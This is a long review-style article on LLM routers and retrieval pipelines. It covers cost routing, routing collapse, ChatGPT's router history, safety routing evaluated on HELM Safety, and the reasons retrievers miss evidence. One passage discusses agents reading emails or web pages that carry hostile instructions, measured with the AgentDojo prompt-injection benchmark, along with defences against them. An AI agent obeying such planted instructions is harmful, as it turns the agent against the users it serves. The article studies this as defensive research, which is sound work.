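The usual rule also rewards a router for escalating questions with short answers. A correct short answer adds as much to accuracy as a correct long one, but it costs less because the price rises with the number of tokens the model writes. With gpt-oss-20b and Opus 5, escalating the fifth of questions with the shortest answers gave an accuracy of 59.5%. Escalating the hardest fifth gave an accuracy only 1.6 points higher and cost more than 60 times as much.

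Harder questions tend to get longer answers, so a router that matched models to difficulty would send the questions with longer answers to stronger, more expensive models. In five of the 14 settings, routers did the reverse, a pattern Wang and colleagues call *length reversal*. In the airline's case, the strong model might get a question about the fee for a second bag while the weak one explains how to rebook a family across three airlines. The researchers propose charging every answer at its model's average cost when testing a router, because the router chooses the model but doesn't control the length of the answer.

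Most of the routers' choices also depended heavily on the question's subject. For each setting, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the choice of model depended on which benchmark the question came from, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Thirteen settings scored between 0.36 and 0.79, whereas a router that followed true difficulty perfectly would have scored between 0.19 and 0.31. Within a single benchmark, most settings showed no measurable tendency to send harder questions to stronger models.

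In *semantic matching*, a router recognises the kind of question and always sends that kind to the same model. This can look efficient in a test that mixes easy benchmarks with hard ones, because identifying the benchmark gives a rough guess at difficulty. But if the mathematics problems in the router's training data happened to be hard, it will send even simple arithmetic to a strong, more expensive model. An airline whose past refund requests were complicated could pay the higher price for every refund request, including those that one line of the fare rules would answer.

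### Oversized rosters

A router's *roster* is the set of models it can choose from. OrcaRouter had 187 models in its roster and used 96 of them on the 800 questions. Not Diamond had 132 and used five. A large roster is attractive on the assumptions that mid-priced models suit questions of medium difficulty and that different models are good at different subjects.

Wang and colleagues found little support for either. In their tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 points below Opus 5 and cost 96% less, which left almost no room for a useful model in between. When they simulated routers that were given each question's true difficulty, the best pair of models was at most one point less accurate than the best roster of any size. Predictions of which questions a model would get right improved only slightly when they accounted for its particular strengths as well as its overall ability.

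Specialisation may matter more with other sets of models. On SPROUT, an older dataset with more varied models, routing by subject beat routing by difficulty, and models could become more specialised in future. For the models of mid-2026, though, adding another model mainly gives the router another way to choose badly. When a router does worse than a random mix, Wang and colleagues consider the set of models the more likely cause.

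### A router that does follow difficulty

To test whether a router could avoid these patterns, Wang and colleagues built one with the same pair, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5. It predicts a question's difficulty from the numbers that another model, Qwen3.5-27B, computes while processing the question. If the predicted difficulty is above a threshold, the question goes to Opus 5. This router did send harder questions to the stronger model, but it was no more accurate than the random mix, scoring 0.2 to 0.7 points lower at three budgets.

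One reason is that the two models are so close. Even on questions that at least half of the 26 models failed, Opus 5 led Gemini by 7.2 points, with a margin of error of 7.6. Replacing Gemini with the much weaker gpt-oss-20b widens the gap but doesn't help, because the hardest questions also tend to have the longest and most expensive answers. With that pair and a budget of $40 per 1,000 questions, a router given each question's exact difficulty scored 6.4 points below the random mix. So an operator who sends the hardest questions to the best model may get fewer correct answers for the same money.

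Real routers also have to guess how hard a question is. Wang and colleagues' best predictor had a gamma of 0.59 when its training data covered all eight categories, but only 0.12 when the question came from a category it had not seen. Ten times as much training data did not improve how well it ordered questions within an unseen benchmark. They suspect that a question's text contains little information about its difficulty.

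### Overpaying out of habit

With a generous budget, some routers make the opposite error and use the strongest model for nearly everything. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) studied this pattern, known as routing collapse, in *When LLM Routers Overpay*. They capped the price of an answer and let each router choose among the models under the cap. On RouterBench, a public dataset with 11 models, several routers sent almost every question to GPT-4 once the cap allowed it. A perfect router, given every result in advance and choosing the cheapest of the models tied for best, used GPT-4 for under 20% of questions.

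Routers can overpay in this sense only in a tie, when a cheaper model would have done just as well. Ties occurred on 94.7% of RouterBench's test questions. To find out why routers choose the expensive model in ties, Lai and colleagues split each router's score for a model into two parts: the model's average score over all questions, and an adjustment for the particular question. One common type of router, based on regression, preferred the expensive model in 97.6% of ties. When it used only the averages, which don't depend on the question, it did so in 98.6% of ties. With only the adjustments, this router and two others preferred the expensive model in 46.0% to 49.4% of ties, about as often as they would by chance.

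The routers had therefore learned a general preference for GPT-4, which outweighed anything they had learned about the question. Random prediction errors can't explain the pattern, because they would favour the cheap model as often as the expensive one. Removing this preference isn't a good remedy, because it often led routers to choose worse models when quality did differ. Lai and colleagues instead trained a router, EquiRouter, to rank models by quality and prefer the cheaper one in a tie. It was more cost-efficient than existing routers on RouterBench and three other benchmarks. Jev, the decision model from TypeSafe AI, also overpaid substantially on three of these four benchmarks, although nobody had trained it for routing.

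### More effort from the same model

Escalation can also mean spending more computation with the same model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, gave competition mathematics problems to gpt-oss-120b under four procedures. On the 423 test problems, the results were:

| Procedure | Average tokens | Solved |
|---|---|---|
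| One direct attempt | 18,200 | 56.3% |
| Repeated self-correction | 47,600 | 78.5% |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 401,900 | 84.9% |
| Deliberation among several agents | 622,100 | 88.9% |

A router then had to choose a procedure for each problem before seeing any result. The correct choice was the lowest-effort procedure that had solved the problem. As the router, gpt-oss-120b chose too little effort for 18.0% of problems and too much for 33.3%. Larger Llama and Gemma models chose too little for only 6–11%, but too much for 63–71%. Yang and colleagues also counted any attempt at a problem that no procedure had solved as too much effort. These problems made up 7.3% of the full benchmark, and a router could avoid that excess only by not attempting them.

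The Llama and Gemma routers solved 80–83% of the problems using an average of 156,000 to 280,000 tokens. A random mix of self-correction and deliberation would solve about the same share over the same range of token use. The gpt-oss-120b router solved 73.8% with 71,300 tokens, while a fixed rule of using self-correction on every problem solved more problems with a third fewer tokens.

Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which asks the model how likely it is to solve the problem in one attempt and uses self-correction if the answer is below 70%. This solved 78.0% of problems with 45,000 tokens, a much better use of tokens than the gpt-oss-120b router's but barely different from always using self-correction. The model was fairly good at recognising its own failures. After answering, it stated lower confidence in the wrong answer than in the right one in 88% of pairs. But its confidence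 was a poor guide to which of the more token-intensive procedures would correct a failed attempt. A cascade with several ways to escalate needs to judge both whether an attempt has failed and which procedure would correct it.

### When routing saves money

Routing is meant to save money, since model prices differ enormously and many requests are easy. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (September 2026) introduced a router that estimates each request's complexity and weighs the expected quality of an answer against its cost. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, reported in InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026), the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5 at a third of the cost.

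That trade-off could be acceptable for drafting routine replies but not for calculating refunds. The result also doesn't show that the router chooses well. If a cheap model costs 4% as much as Opus 5.5, roughly the ratio between Wang and colleagues' two models, a random mix could send about 31% of requests to Opus 5.5 for a third of the full price. That mix would beat Cloudflare's router if the cheap model's success rate were less than about 14 percentage points below that of Opus 5.5.

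*Auto Routing Benchmark*, from LiteLLM, a vendor of software for sending requests to many models, includes such a control. It shuffles the router's choices among three Gemini models while keeping the total cost the same. At a saving of about 58%, a router that matches requests by meaning did significantly better than the shuffled version and got 82 of 90 exact-answer questions right. A router that scores complexity with hand-written rules got 71 right and did not significantly beat the control. The benchmark is the best evidence here that a router can choose better than chance. It is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results because their control used two models they had picked for value, while LiteLLM's used the router's own three. A router could therefore beat LiteLLM's control but not theirs because of the models it has to choose from.

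Savings also depend on the prompts the router receives. In another test, LiteLLM compared its router with sending everything to Opus 5. On 220 prompts from six benchmarks, the router saved 40.4% and kept 97.1% of Opus 5's quality. On a larger set of 8,399 questions, it saved 74.5% but kept only 87.3% of the quality.

The reported savings also depend on the comparison. LiteLLM reports spending $11,736 on 272,876 requests from its own users between April and August 2026, 51.1% less than the $23,985 it would have paid to send them all to its most expensive model. Only 5% of the requests went to that model, and a company that would otherwise have used a mid-priced one would save less. The evidence on quality is much thinner than the evidence on cost. A language model judged 143 responses and rated the router's answer at least as good as the current model's in 88.1% of cases.

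Switching models has less benefit in long conversations, because providers can store the processed form of earlier text and reuse it cheaply, but a different model has to process that text again. Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) describes using this kind of caching together with routing to cut the bill for its AI code reviewer, so the 68% saving did not come from routing alone. A short message can also hide what is at stake. "Yes, go ahead" looks trivial even if it approves a payment, and InfoQ reports that practitioners doubt whether Cloudflare's estimate of a request's stakes will stay reliable over a long agent session. TrueFoundry, which sells a similar router, lets a conversation move up to a stronger model but never back down. This prevents a misleadingly simple follow-up from sending a difficult conversation to a weaker model,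 but it also means that the stronger model handles everything that comes after.

A router that meets an operator's limits in testing may still break them on new requests. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) set limits on the error rate among answered questions and on the share of questions a router could decline, then picked the cheapest candidate that met both on a test sample from RouterBench. On fresh questions, 32.2% of the chosen routers broke at least one limit, by an average of 3.15 percentage points. Choosing the cheapest of many candidates favours routers that met the limits on the sample by chance. A selection method that allowed for sampling error and required an extra five-point margin reduced the failure rate to 0.73%, but it selected routers that cost more to run.

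## Can routing be relied on for safety in live services?

A service can also use routing for safety, by sending risky requests to the model that handles them best. OpenAI added such a system to ChatGPT in September 2025 and withdrew it from free users less than three months later. There is little public evidence that this kind of routing protects people. In a test on 44 models, published in October 2026, a safety router given unfamiliar kinds of harmful request usually sent every request to one model.

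### The switch that failed at launch

ChatGPT's first router was meant to improve answers, not safety. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, included several models. Some were fast and cheap, and others were slower because they reasoned at length before answering. A router chose between them for each request. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the router as a way to replace a menu of models that had become a "very confusing mess".

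GPT-5's router broke for part of a day, and some questions that needed a reasoning model didn't reach one. As a result, "GPT-5 seemed way dumber", Altman said in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*. Users shared examples of its simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. They couldn't easily tell whether a mistake came from a weak model or from the router choosing the wrong one.

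Many users also objected to losing control over which model they got. Some had relied on an older model as a therapist or friend, and others suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. OpenAI brought back an earlier model, GPT-4o, for paying users, adjusted the rule for switching and promised to show more clearly which model was answering. It also let people choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

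### Moving sensitive conversations to another model

On 2 September 2025, after criticism of how ChatGPT handled mental health emergencies, OpenAI announced a second use for the router in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The company said the router would soon send some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Its stated reason was that, in its tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had better resisted attempts to get around them.

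By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router decided message by message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. Turley was responding to "strong reactions" to answers in GPT-4o conversations. GPT-4o was no longer the default, so these users had chosen it, but the new system could override their choice when they wrote about something emotional.

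OpenAI had some evidence for moving people away from GPT-4o. In its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), mental health experts compared GPT-4o's answers with those of an updated GPT-5. The new model gave 39% fewer undesired answers in difficult conversations about conditions such as psychosis, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance on AI. However, the experts agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, and the comparison tested the default chat model, while the September plan was to use a reasoning model.

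These results show how models behave once a conversation is routed to them, but not how well the router finds the right conversations. Finding them is difficult because distress is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, it would catch 45 of the 50 with such signs and flag about 1,000 others, so about 96% of the switches it triggered would be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that catching a useful share of the rare cases means tolerating some false positives, but it didn't publish error rates for its router.

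A false positive does little harm if the second model is just as good at ordinary conversation, though it will still annoy someone who prefers the first. A missed case could be much more serious, and misses are more likely when the router judges each message without its history. OpenAI has described a remedy called safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use when a serious concern arises.

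### Withdrawal from free users

In a release note dated 11 December 2025, OpenAI announced the end of automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan (Storyboard18, *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant*, 2025). These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected reasoning themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching. OpenAI wrote in the note, which Devicebase reproduces, that it made the change "to maximize choice".

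The commercial reasons may have been stronger. *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, The Decoder's summary of a WIRED report, cites an unnamed source who said the router had reduced daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The router had also raised costs. Soon after the launch, Altman said the share of free users using reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience.

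The withdrawal also ended the routing of distressed users to models meant for such conversations. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety benchmarks. This is a reasonable defence, because a safer default model also helps people whose distress a router would have missed. But The Decoder's summary doesn't say whether OpenAI compared GPT-5.2 Instant with the reasoning model that would otherwise have answered, which is the relevant comparison. The episode shows that a safeguard built into a product feature can disappear when the company drops the feature for other reasons.

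### Reports of a smaller model answering

In July and August 2026, paying subscribers reported that a weaker model was answering requests they had sent to a stronger one. Several users in the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* had selected GPT-5.6 Pro and then checked the data OpenAI's server returned. One field showed the model they had chosen, but the field for the "resolved" model showed GPT-5.5 mini. In a second thread, *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a user recorded the same mismatch for a request to GPT-5.6 Thinking on 23 August and found that routing had returned to normal on 26 August.

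OpenAI staff confirmed part of this when they closed the first thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*. They wrote that access to some models "may be temporarily limited based on account activity", even for paying subscribers. They said that they had improved the behaviour but that it would not stop completely, and declined to describe the checks. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists possible reasons for a limit, including suspicious logins, possible violations of the terms of service and recent changes to a subscription.

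In its public replies, OpenAI did not confirm whether GPT-5.5 mini wrote the answers in question, how many people the problem affected, or whether such answers counted towards a subscriber's Pro allowance. The server data makes substitution the most likely explanation, and OpenAI's statement about temporary limits is consistent with that explanation. Other evidence from users is weaker. One subscriber sent the same prompt at five settings and ranked the answers without knowing which was which. Pro came last, but one prompt is not enough to identify which model answered.

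Users also guessed at OpenAI's motives. Some thought it had moved computing power to developing new models, and others suspected a crackdown on shared accounts. Neither guess explains every report, but the second fits the help page better, and one affected user eventually saw a warning that someone else might be using the account.

In both August 2025 and August 2026, users often couldn't see which model had answered. A label in the interface may not solve this. One user in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* reported that replies were still labelled "5.6 Sol used" when the server data showed GPT-5.5 mini. Asking ChatGPT, as Turley suggested, is also unreliable, because language models can be wrong about their own names. Giving users more settings doesn't help if the service can override them. On 6 August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a slider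 for how much thought goes into each response, but one user in the second thread chose a high setting and reported instant answers full of errors.

Someone who selects a strong model for a question about medication may check its answer less carefully. If the service routes the question to a weaker model without telling them, they have no reason to be more careful.

### A safety router against one fixed model

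OpenAI's reply in December 2025 implied that a safe enough default model could replace a safety router. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested that idea with other models. Its router predicts how likely each model is to respond harmfully to a request, based on the request's text, and picks the model with the lowest predicted risk. The test used HELM Safety, a public benchmark with recorded responses from 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Two language models had judged the responses. Harm is the share of requests that get a harmful response.

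A router is useful only if it does better than sending everything to the best single model. Researchers can identify that model in two ways. They can look at the test results and choose the model that did best, or they can choose it from separate training data, as the operator of a live service would have to. The difference is the *selection cost*:

selection cost = harm of the model chosen in advance − harm of the model chosen in hindsight

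Suppose model A gives harmful responses to 10% of the training requests and model B to 12%, so an operator chooses A. On a new category of request, A gives harmful responses 30% of the time and B 15%. The selection cost is the chosen model's rate minus the lowest rate among the models, which here is 15 percentage points. It can't be negative, because the chosen model's rate can't be below the lowest.

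Bhatti and Vaddina found that this cost was small for familiar kinds of request. When they split the requests at random, so that the training and test data covered the same categories, it ranged from 0.003 with two models to 0.030 with all 44. When they tested on categories missing from the training data, it ranged from 0.045 to 0.113. That was enough to change the verdict on the router, as these average rates of harm on unseen categories show:

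| Models available | Best model, chosen in hindsight | Router | Best model, chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

The router looks harmful compared with the second column and helpful compared with the last. In every group of test requests, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful responses, so no router could have beaten the choice made in hindsight, but an operator could not have known in advance which model to choose.

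### Why the router mostly used one model

The router's advantage over the model chosen in advance did not come from matching requests to models. Bhatti and Vaddina gave each model *i* a risk score for each request *x*:

score = λ pᵢ(x) + (1 − λ) p̄ᵢ

Here *pᵢ(x)* is the predicted risk for that request, *p̄ᵢ* is the model's average predicted risk over all requests, and *λ* sets the weight of each. The router uses only the predicted risk for the individual request at *λ* = 1, while at *λ* = 0 it ignores the request and always uses the model with the lowest average risk.

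The training data determined *λ*. With three, five or 44 models, *λ* was always 0, so the router was just another way of choosing one model. With two models, *λ* was 0 in four of five rounds and 0.2 in the other. In 91% of the two-model tests, the router sent every request to the same model an operator would have chosen in advance. Almost all of its average gain came from the remaining tests, where it chose a different, safer model.

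A likely reason is that the text of a request gives little information about which models will fail on an unfamiliar category. Bhatti and Vaddina measured the predictions with AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a harmful case a higher risk than a harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Their predictor scored 0.86 on familiar categories but only 0.65 on new ones. The largest text-embedding model they tried raised the score on new categories to 0.69.

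Routing helped when the categories were familiar. On random splits, the router beat even the model chosen in hindsight, by an average of 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. A service whose harmful requests change little could benefit, but new kinds of request are a large part of what a safety system has to handle. Users can also try to influence which model a router picks.

The size of the loss from selection is less certain than its direction. With all 44 models and unseen categories, it was 0.113 when Bhatti and Vaddina combined the two judges' labels but 0.012 with the GPT judge alone. Copyright requests also accounted for much of the difference between familiar and unseen categories, and without them the two-model gap fell from 0.041 to 0.011. Only three of seven safety datasets met the statistical test that the researchers had fixed in advance. On another benchmark, the hindsight comparison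 showed no loss when all 20 models were available. Bhatti and Vaddina could not recheck earlier studies of safety routing because none of those they found had released results for individual requests.

Choosing one safe model can also mean more refusals of harmless requests. The least harmful of the 44 models refused them at 1.62 times the median rate, which a comparison based only on harm would not show.

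### Routing before an agent starts work

Agents that use software tools are harder to protect by routing because the danger may appear only after the router has chosen a model, for example when the agent opens an email or web page that contains hostile instructions. Bhatti and Vaddina examined this with AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks. They calculated how much harm a router could prevent if it knew in advance how every model would behave on every task. Even that router was at most two percentage points better than the single model an operator would have chosen.

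One reason is that the safest setup, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed on only 0.2% of tasks, compared with 1.1% for the next best, so a router could improve very little. Bhatti and Vaddina point out that routing might be worth more if several models had serious but different weaknesses, which none of their data covered. On AgentDojo, adding a defence to a weaker model helped much more than routing could. Against one family of attacks, the strongest defence reduced GPT-4o's rate of harm from 47.7% to 6.8%.

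## Why does a retriever miss the evidence it needs?

Any model the router picks can apply a private fare rule only if the retriever finds it. Suppose the passenger bought her Lisbon ticket in February and the airline changed its rules in March. The assistant needs the February version of the rule on refunds for flights the airline cancels. That version is in the document store, but the system can lose it when it decides whether to search, rewrites the question, splits documents into passages, compares passages with the question, reranks the results or cuts the list short.

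### Deciding whether to search

Searching takes time and can bring in distracting text, so some systems skip it when the model seems able to answer without it. The airline's assistant might then answer from its training data and give another airline's refund rule.

*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) studied whether a system can predict when retrieval will help. Two models, with 8 and 10 billion parameters, answered questions from three public datasets with and without five Wikipedia passages. Retrieval improved answers on average, but on one dataset, HotpotQA, it made more than 30% of them worse.

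Before the search, statistics about the question's words, such as how rare they are, barely predicted how much retrieval would help, with a correlation of roughly 0 to 0.1. A model trained to read the question and the retrieved passages reached 0.50 at best. The most accurate predictor, at 0.45 to 0.89, also compared the finished answers with and without retrieval, so it saved no work because both answers had to be generated first.

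Another predictor needed less compute. It used the answering model's internal activations just before the model wrote anything, though it still needed the retrieved passages. In one test with keyword search, GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 1. On the Natural Questions dataset, always retrieving scored 0.477, never retrieving scored 0.380, and using the predictor to decide when to retrieve scored about 0.50. The predictor added almost nothing on HotpotQA. Its gains were generally smaller with a better search method, which returned fewer distracting passages.

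These questions concerned public facts that a model may have memorised. A model is unlikely to have memorised an airline's private rules, so the airline's assistant should probably search every time. The predictors that ran before the search used only word statistics, so asking a large model whether it needs to search might work better.

### Rewriting the question

Many systems have a language model turn the user's message into a search query. If the airline's assistant searches for "Lisbon flight refund", the query leaves out who cancelled, and the rule that applies depends on that.

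*Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) describes a similar loss. The question was about a "final actual total", but on its second search the agent looked for the "total amount allocated" and found a later, separate transfer of money. Its answer scored 2.00 on the study's composite scale, while a system that searched only once scored 4.75.

### Splitting documents into passages

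Retrievers usually index short passages, not whole documents. If an airline's rulebook gives its dates of validity in a heading and the refund terms two pages later, splitting the rulebook puts them in different passages. The refund passages from the February and March versions then look almost identical, and neither includes the dates when it applied.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, identify this loss of dates, authorship and section structure as a basic weakness of retrieval. One of their tests uses questions that identify a scientific paper by its first author's surname or a few words of its title. A paragraph cut off from its title page contains neither. In one setup, the researchers add details such as the paper's title back to the retrieved paragraphs. This helps the model that writes the answer, but it doesn't help the search,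 which has already chosen the paragraphs. The airline could improve the search by storing the dates with each passage and excluding rules that did not apply in February.

### Similarity and relevance

A passage is relevant if it helps to answer the question, but an embedding search measures how similar the two texts are in meaning. "Refunds are available after departure" and "Refunds are not available after departure" may have vectors that are close together, because they share a subject and differ by one word. The same can happen with two versions of a rule that differ only in a date or a sum. Conversely, a relevant passage may be worded very differently from the question. A passenger who writes that her mother has died and she can't travel needs the rule on bereavement waivers, but her message may share no important word with it.

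*OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) tested queries of this last kind, in which a document is relevant because of a latent property that barely appears in its wording. For three of the five tasks, a person chose the kind of property to look for, such as an implied opinion. Language models then recorded the specific property they found in each document, grouped documents that shared one, and wrote a query for each group without reusing the documents' distinctive words. The other two tasks had known answers, either the author of a text or the passage of a hearing that a query described.

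Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Every search used Google's Gemini-Embedding-2, and GPT-5.2 did the rewriting, the repeated searching and the reranking. Before the reranking, the researchers added any missing relevant documents to the pool of search results.

| Documents to find | Collection size | One search | Rewritten query | Agent, four searches | Reranker with relevant documents supplied |
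|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets that imply an opinion | 72,122 | 0.135 | 0.142 | 0.226 | 0.478 |
| Chatbot conversations with a given failure | 507,729 | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.108 | 0.435 |
| Mathematics problems that need the same technique | 3,508 | 0.195 | 0.183 | 0.199 | 0.317 |
| Texts by the same author on other topics | 10,389 | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.061 | 0.515 |
| One exchange in a congressional hearing | 213,650 | 0.059 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 0.913 |

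GPT-5.2 could recognise many documents that the searches failed to find. For the hearings, a single search ranked the right exchange in the top ten for 7.9% of queries. When the exchange was guaranteed to be among the candidates, the reranker placed it in the top ten for 95.7%. Rewriting queries as search keywords hurt results most when the task was to match an author, perhaps because keywords preserve a text's topic but not its style.

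OpenAI models helped to create the labels, so GPT-5.2 may agree with them too readily. That can't explain the gap for authors and hearings, where the right answers did not depend on a model's judgement. More importantly, Tchuindjo and colleagues built the benchmark to expose this gap, so its scores are weak evidence of how often ordinary searches fail. On several older benchmarks, good search systems recovered much of the reranker's score.

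The benchmark also shows that a retriever can fail to apply an exclusion in a query. The tweet queries were for tweets that only implied a given opinion, but LateOn, a small retrieval model, often returned tweets that stated it outright.

A developer can have a language model describe each document's hidden properties in advance and index the descriptions. For example, the airline could label a rule "applies after a death in the family". On the mathematics task, this raised one embedding model's score from 0.098 to 0.138. Indexing the properties the researchers had used to build the benchmark raised it to 0.276, so most of the possible gain depended on describing the right property.

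### Combinations an embedding cannot return

Embeddings also have a mathematical limit on which documents a search can return together. Suppose four fare rules are arrows on a flat page, pointing north, east, south and west. A question is a fifth arrow, and the search returns the two rules closest to it in angle. Those two are always neighbours, such as north and east, so no question can retrieve north with south or east with west. If the rule on airline cancellations points north and the rule on infants points south, a parent who needs both will never get them together.

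Adding dimensions, or numbers per vector, makes more combinations possible. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated a minimum. Suppose that for every set of *k* documents out of *n*, some question must score all *k* at least 2*γ* higher than every other document. The number of dimensions *d* must then satisfy

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

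Here *C(n, k)* is the number of different sets. The proof gives each set its own question vector and shows that any two of these vectors are at least 2*γ* apart. Balls of radius *γ* around the vectors therefore don't overlap, and at most (1 + 1/*γ*)^*d* such balls fit into the available space.

For pairs from 100 documents, *C(n, k)* is 4,950. With a score gap of 0.2, *γ* is 0.1 and the formula gives 3.5, so at least four dimensions are necessary. The true requirement is higher. Weller and colleagues needed more than 18 dimensions for 100 documents when they fitted vectors directly to the answers. For sets of 1,000 from a million documents, the formula gives a minimum of 3,296 dimensions, close to the 4,096 of the largest embeddings used in research. The limit therefore matters more to someone who wants every document of a certain kind than to a passenger who needs two or three rules.

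Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short profiles listing what people like and 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?" Each question has two right answers, and together the answers cover nearly every possible pair from a group of 46 people. Leading embedding models struggled to rank even 20% of the right profiles in their top 100 results. BM25, which matches words, was close to perfect, but its score on a 46-profile version fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the words with synonyms.

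Vectors fitted directly to the answers solved the 46-profile version with only 12 dimensions, so the mathematical limit does not explain these failures. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found that embedding models produce poor vectors for the questions. They kept each document's existing vector and used the right answers to calculate the best vector they could for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors could retrieve at least 95% of the relevant documents. The embedding models' own question vectors rarely retrieved more than 50%, and often less than 25%.

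The models had mostly failed to learn where to place new questions. After training on LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B was perfect on the training questions but found 6.8% of the right profiles for new ones. A *multi-vector* model, which keeps several vectors per text and can match individual words, found 99.8%. Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that certain ranking tasks do require single vectors of exponential size, while multi-vector embeddings of polynomial size are enough. For the airline, though, adding word matching or a multi-vector model looks more promising than using a larger embedding.

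### A preference for machine-written text

Some retrievers rank text written by a language model above human-written text with the same meaning. A generated summary that says "we refund cancelled flights" could then outrank the airline's official rule, which also gives the deadline for claiming a refund.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that paired human passages with machine-written versions. The five retrievers trained mainly on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages favoured the machine-written versions on every dataset, and 61 of the 70 differences were statistically significant. Results for the other eight were mixed.

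Training appears to cause retrievers' preference for machine-generated text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested the retriever Contriever on scientific claims before and after training on MS MARCO, a large public set of search questions with labelled passages. Before this training, its top-result score was 27.7 for human text and 22.7 for machine text. Afterward, the scores were 24.0 and 31.0.

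The two studies differ on how much *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, contributes. Huang and colleagues found that MS MARCO's relevant passages and machine-written passages tend to be more predictable than the texts they were compared with, so a retriever could learn predictability as a shortcut. But the correlation between perplexity and retrieval scores was only −0.02 to −0.03, and Xion and Nejdl found that their measure of perplexity agreed with relevance little better than chance. Perplexity alone explains very little, and Huang and colleagues suggest that retrievers learn a broader set of surface features. They reduced the preference by balancing those features in the training examples, and also by removing the associated component from the finished embeddings.

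### Reranking and the cut-off

Even if the search returns the February rule, a reranker may put the newer March rule above it. The system then keeps only the top *k* passages. If *k* is five and the store holds five near-identical help pages about refunds, those pages can fill all five places and exclude the February rule.

On the mathematics task, GPT-5.2 ranked only 31% of the relevant problems in the top ten and 81% in the top 100, although all of them were in its pool. When Tchuindjo and colleagues also showed it the solutions, the top-ten figure rose to 46%, so part of the difficulty was that the problem statements didn't reveal the technique.

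A cut-off does more harm when an answer needs several passages. Suppose a family's refund depends on three rules, and each has an 80% chance of being in the top five results. If the chances are independent, the retriever returns at least one rule 99% of the time but all three only 51% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern with news articles, where retrieval returned at least one relevant passage much more reliably than all the passages a question required. Raising the cut-off *k* recovers some of the missing passages but also gives the model more irrelevant text, which can mislead it.

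### How many wrong answers come from retrieval?

*Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 200 wrong answers that its system, ThreadRAG, gave to HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. ThreadRAG retrieves five results, links parts of them into a graph and passes a selection to the answering model.

- **Retrieval:** in 149 cases (74.5%), the initial search found no document with the required evidence.
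- **Answering model:** in 42 cases (21%), the model had the full evidence and still answered wrongly.
- **Selection from the graph:** in 9 cases (4.5%), the system found the evidence and then discarded it.

These proportions describe one system on one dataset. They are also shares of the wrong answers, so they change when another part of the system improves. Suppose a system makes 60 retrieval errors and 40 answering errors. If a better answering model cut the answering errors to 20, retrieval's share would rise from 60% to 75% with the retriever unchanged.

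A missing document isn't always the retriever's fault. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evidence that no query could have reached and evidence that the system never asked for. In its example, an agent has to find out who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The agent might settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the newspaper, and spend its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. The publisher was actually Frederick Douglass, and documents about him were available.

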